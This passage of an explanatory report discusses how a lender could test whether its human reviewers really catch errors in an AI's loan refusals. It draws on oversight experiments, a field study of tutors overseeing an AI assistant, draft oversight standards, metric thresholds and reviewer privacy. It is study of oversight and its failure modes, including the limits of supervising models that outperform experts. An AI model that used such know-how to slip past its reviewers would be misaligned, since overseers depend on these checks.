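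The 2026 law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues has a similar structure. Participants answered questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time, and their answers were checked against an answer key. The published rates imply that participants who saw only the AI's answer were right about 49% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone, while those who also saw an explanation were right about 73% of the time, which is better. A lender would therefore need to run the test with the interface its reviewers use.

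Sandwiching also depends on having experts who know the answer. If a model becomes better than every available expert, nobody can score the result this way. Researchers then have to assume that a method that helped trainees supervise a mediocre model will also help experts supervise an excellent one, and an experiment on trainees can't prove that.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of the experiments last about an hour, whereas the lender's reviewers do the same work every day. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on how the assistant should behave. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the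 tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors found the work repetitive, and they didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. As the term went on, they brought the task up less and less in their meetings. Only one tutor's ratings showed a greater feeling of competence with practice between weeks 5 and 9. The tutors also lacked a shared idea of what good behaviour was. One realised that he had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. A reviewer's score for spotting faults can't be reliable when the standard for what counts as a fault keeps changing.

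In week 9, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, receive comments on their feedback and message students. They also revised the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' earlier feedback. Ratings of competence then rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers made several changes at once near the end of term.

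The study also shows why different measures need comparing. In the second workshop, tutors said that sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. Yet in the questionnaires, all but one rated the task's sociability the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature may have made the tutors more aware of what the work still lacked. A rating can fall because people's expectations rose, so the lender shouldn't assume that questionnaire ratings have a fixed scale.

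The field study is about how oversight feels as a job. It doesn't count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and they gave feedback after the conversations instead of approving each answer, so the lender can't use it to predict the hit rate in the twelfth week. It does give the lender a reason to keep measuring after the first week, because boredom and doubt about one's influence take time to develop.

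The tutors were already passing anonymised conversations around privately before the software let them share any. The lender should expect its reviewers to talk about strange files too, so it should plant different errors for different people.

### What the technical standards require

Technical standards could turn the AI Act's general duties into specific tests. The European draft on human oversight is Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, with public comments due by 7 October, so the text may still change.

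According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document contains requirements and guidance. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is more relevant to the lender's supplier than to the lender. The table of contents lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. It also lists a clause on reviewers' competence for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

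A clause called "Testing for automation bias" goes further than telling overseers that the bias exists. But the heading doesn't show whether the test is compulsory, whether it involves real reviewers, or what result would pass. None of the headings mentions the opposite error, rejecting correct recommendations. If the clause also omits it, the standard would have the weakness that Laux and Ruschemeier found in the Act.

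The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. In June 2026 it was in the final stages before publication. It applies to organisations of all types and to the whole life of an AI system. Because it is guidance, it is unlikely to include a compulsory performance test with a pass mark. Until the European standards are ready, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers practical recommendations in a guideline.

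An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act assumes oversight will work, and that each high-risk use should have a compulsory test with people to find out whether it does. Laux and Ruschemeier agree that experiments could be the gold standard, but they doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. They suggest instead a checklist that psychologists verify and update as research advances. A checklist would be cheaper, but an organisation could still satisfy it without catching any errors.

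A standard also can't determine how much oversight is enough. In the report on the Dagstuhl seminar, Langer and colleagues record the legal working group's view that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement. An engineer can tell the lender that its hit rate is 50%, but someone else has to decide whether it is acceptable for half of the wrong refusals to go through.

Complying with the AI Act also would not settle how the GDPR applies. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that a lender used to decide on a loan. The court looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. A lender's refusals could therefore count as automated decisions even if its reviewers were well trained and understood automation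 bias.

### Combining the measures

If a manager averages several measures to get a single number, the result can hide how few errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer opens the necessary documents in 90% of files, scores 90% on a test of the system's known faults, and catches 10% of seeded errors. Her average is about 63%. A colleague who scores 60%, 60% and 70% on the same measures has the same average, although he catches seven times as many seeded errors.

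Different weights wouldn't remove the problem, because a high score on one measure could still offset a very low score on another. The lender should set a minimum for each measure and report each measure's score separately. The invented figures below show how that might look for the whole team.

| Measure | Minimum | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals for which reviewers opened the payslips | 95% | 97% of all 3,000 | Met |
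| New seeded errors caught | 50% | 61% of 200 (interval 54% to 67%) | Met |
| Overrides that were right | More than 50% | 52% of 100 sampled (interval 42% to 62%) | Unclear |
| Confirmed faults dealt with inside 60 days | 60% | 30% of all 40 | Not met |

The third minimum follows from the break-even rule, and the others depend on the stakes and on what the lender can achieve. The lender should set them before it sees the results, with separate minimums for mortgages, for wrong refusals and for groups of applicants whom review might harm. The verdict can also be "unclear", in which case the team has not passed and the underwriters should examine more overrides.

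Meeting one minimum shouldn't excuse missing another, but the response should depend on which one was missed. If reviewers catch enough seeds but nobody corrects the faults they report, retraining the reviewers would be pointless. If they open every document and still miss most of the seeds, the lender can look at their knowledge, their time and how the screen presents the evidence.

More minimums also mean more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of failing by luck, the chance that at least one will fail is 23%. Four such measures applied separately to ten reviewers would produce an average of two false alarms per quarter. This is another reason to set minimums mainly for the team. A team with a true catch rate of 50% has about a 0.2% chance of falling below 40% on 200 seeds. A single reviewer with the same catch rate has a 13% chance of doing so on 20 seeds.

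Some results should count for more than others, whatever the table shows. If random re-decisions show that review increases the number of wrong decisions, perfect scores for knowledge and diligence don't make up for that, unless the errors review corrects would have done more total harm than the ones it introduces.

### Protecting reviewers from misuse of their scores

The same records that show when review is only a formality can also be used to watch employees minute by minute. Catch rates and click logs that identify a reviewer are her personal data under the GDPR, so the lender should decide what it needs them for and collect only what that purpose requires. To find out whether reviewers open the payslips, it needs one log entry per file, not a record of every mouse movement.

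The Dagstuhl report mentions "double-blind oversight" as one way to protect privacy but gives no details. At the lender, this could mean that reviewers don't see applicants' names unless they need them, and that the people who score the reviews don't see the reviewers' names. A small team outside the line of management could keep the list that matches names to records and give managers only the combined results.

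Reviewers should be able to see their own scores and dispute them. The answer key may be wrong, or a seeded file may contain a second fault that justified a different decision. A reviewer who spends longer on each file may have harder cases. If the log measures attention by scrolling, a reviewer who uses a screen reader may look inattentive even though she heard every word of the file.

Individual scores are safest as a reason to talk, practise or look at more files. If the lender wants to use them for pay or dismissal, it needs far more seeds than it can plant in a quarter, and evidence that the score predicts performance in real work. It should also keep its promises about how it will use the scores. If managers say that the seeds are for training and then cite the results in a dismissal, the remaining reviewers will have good reason to hide their mistakes, and the lender will learn less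 from those mistakes.

A person should make any such decision after examining the evidence and hearing the reviewer's account. Uber drivers complained about losing their accounts through automated decisions, and a reviewer who lost her job because a dashboard showed 3 out of 10 would have much the same complaint.
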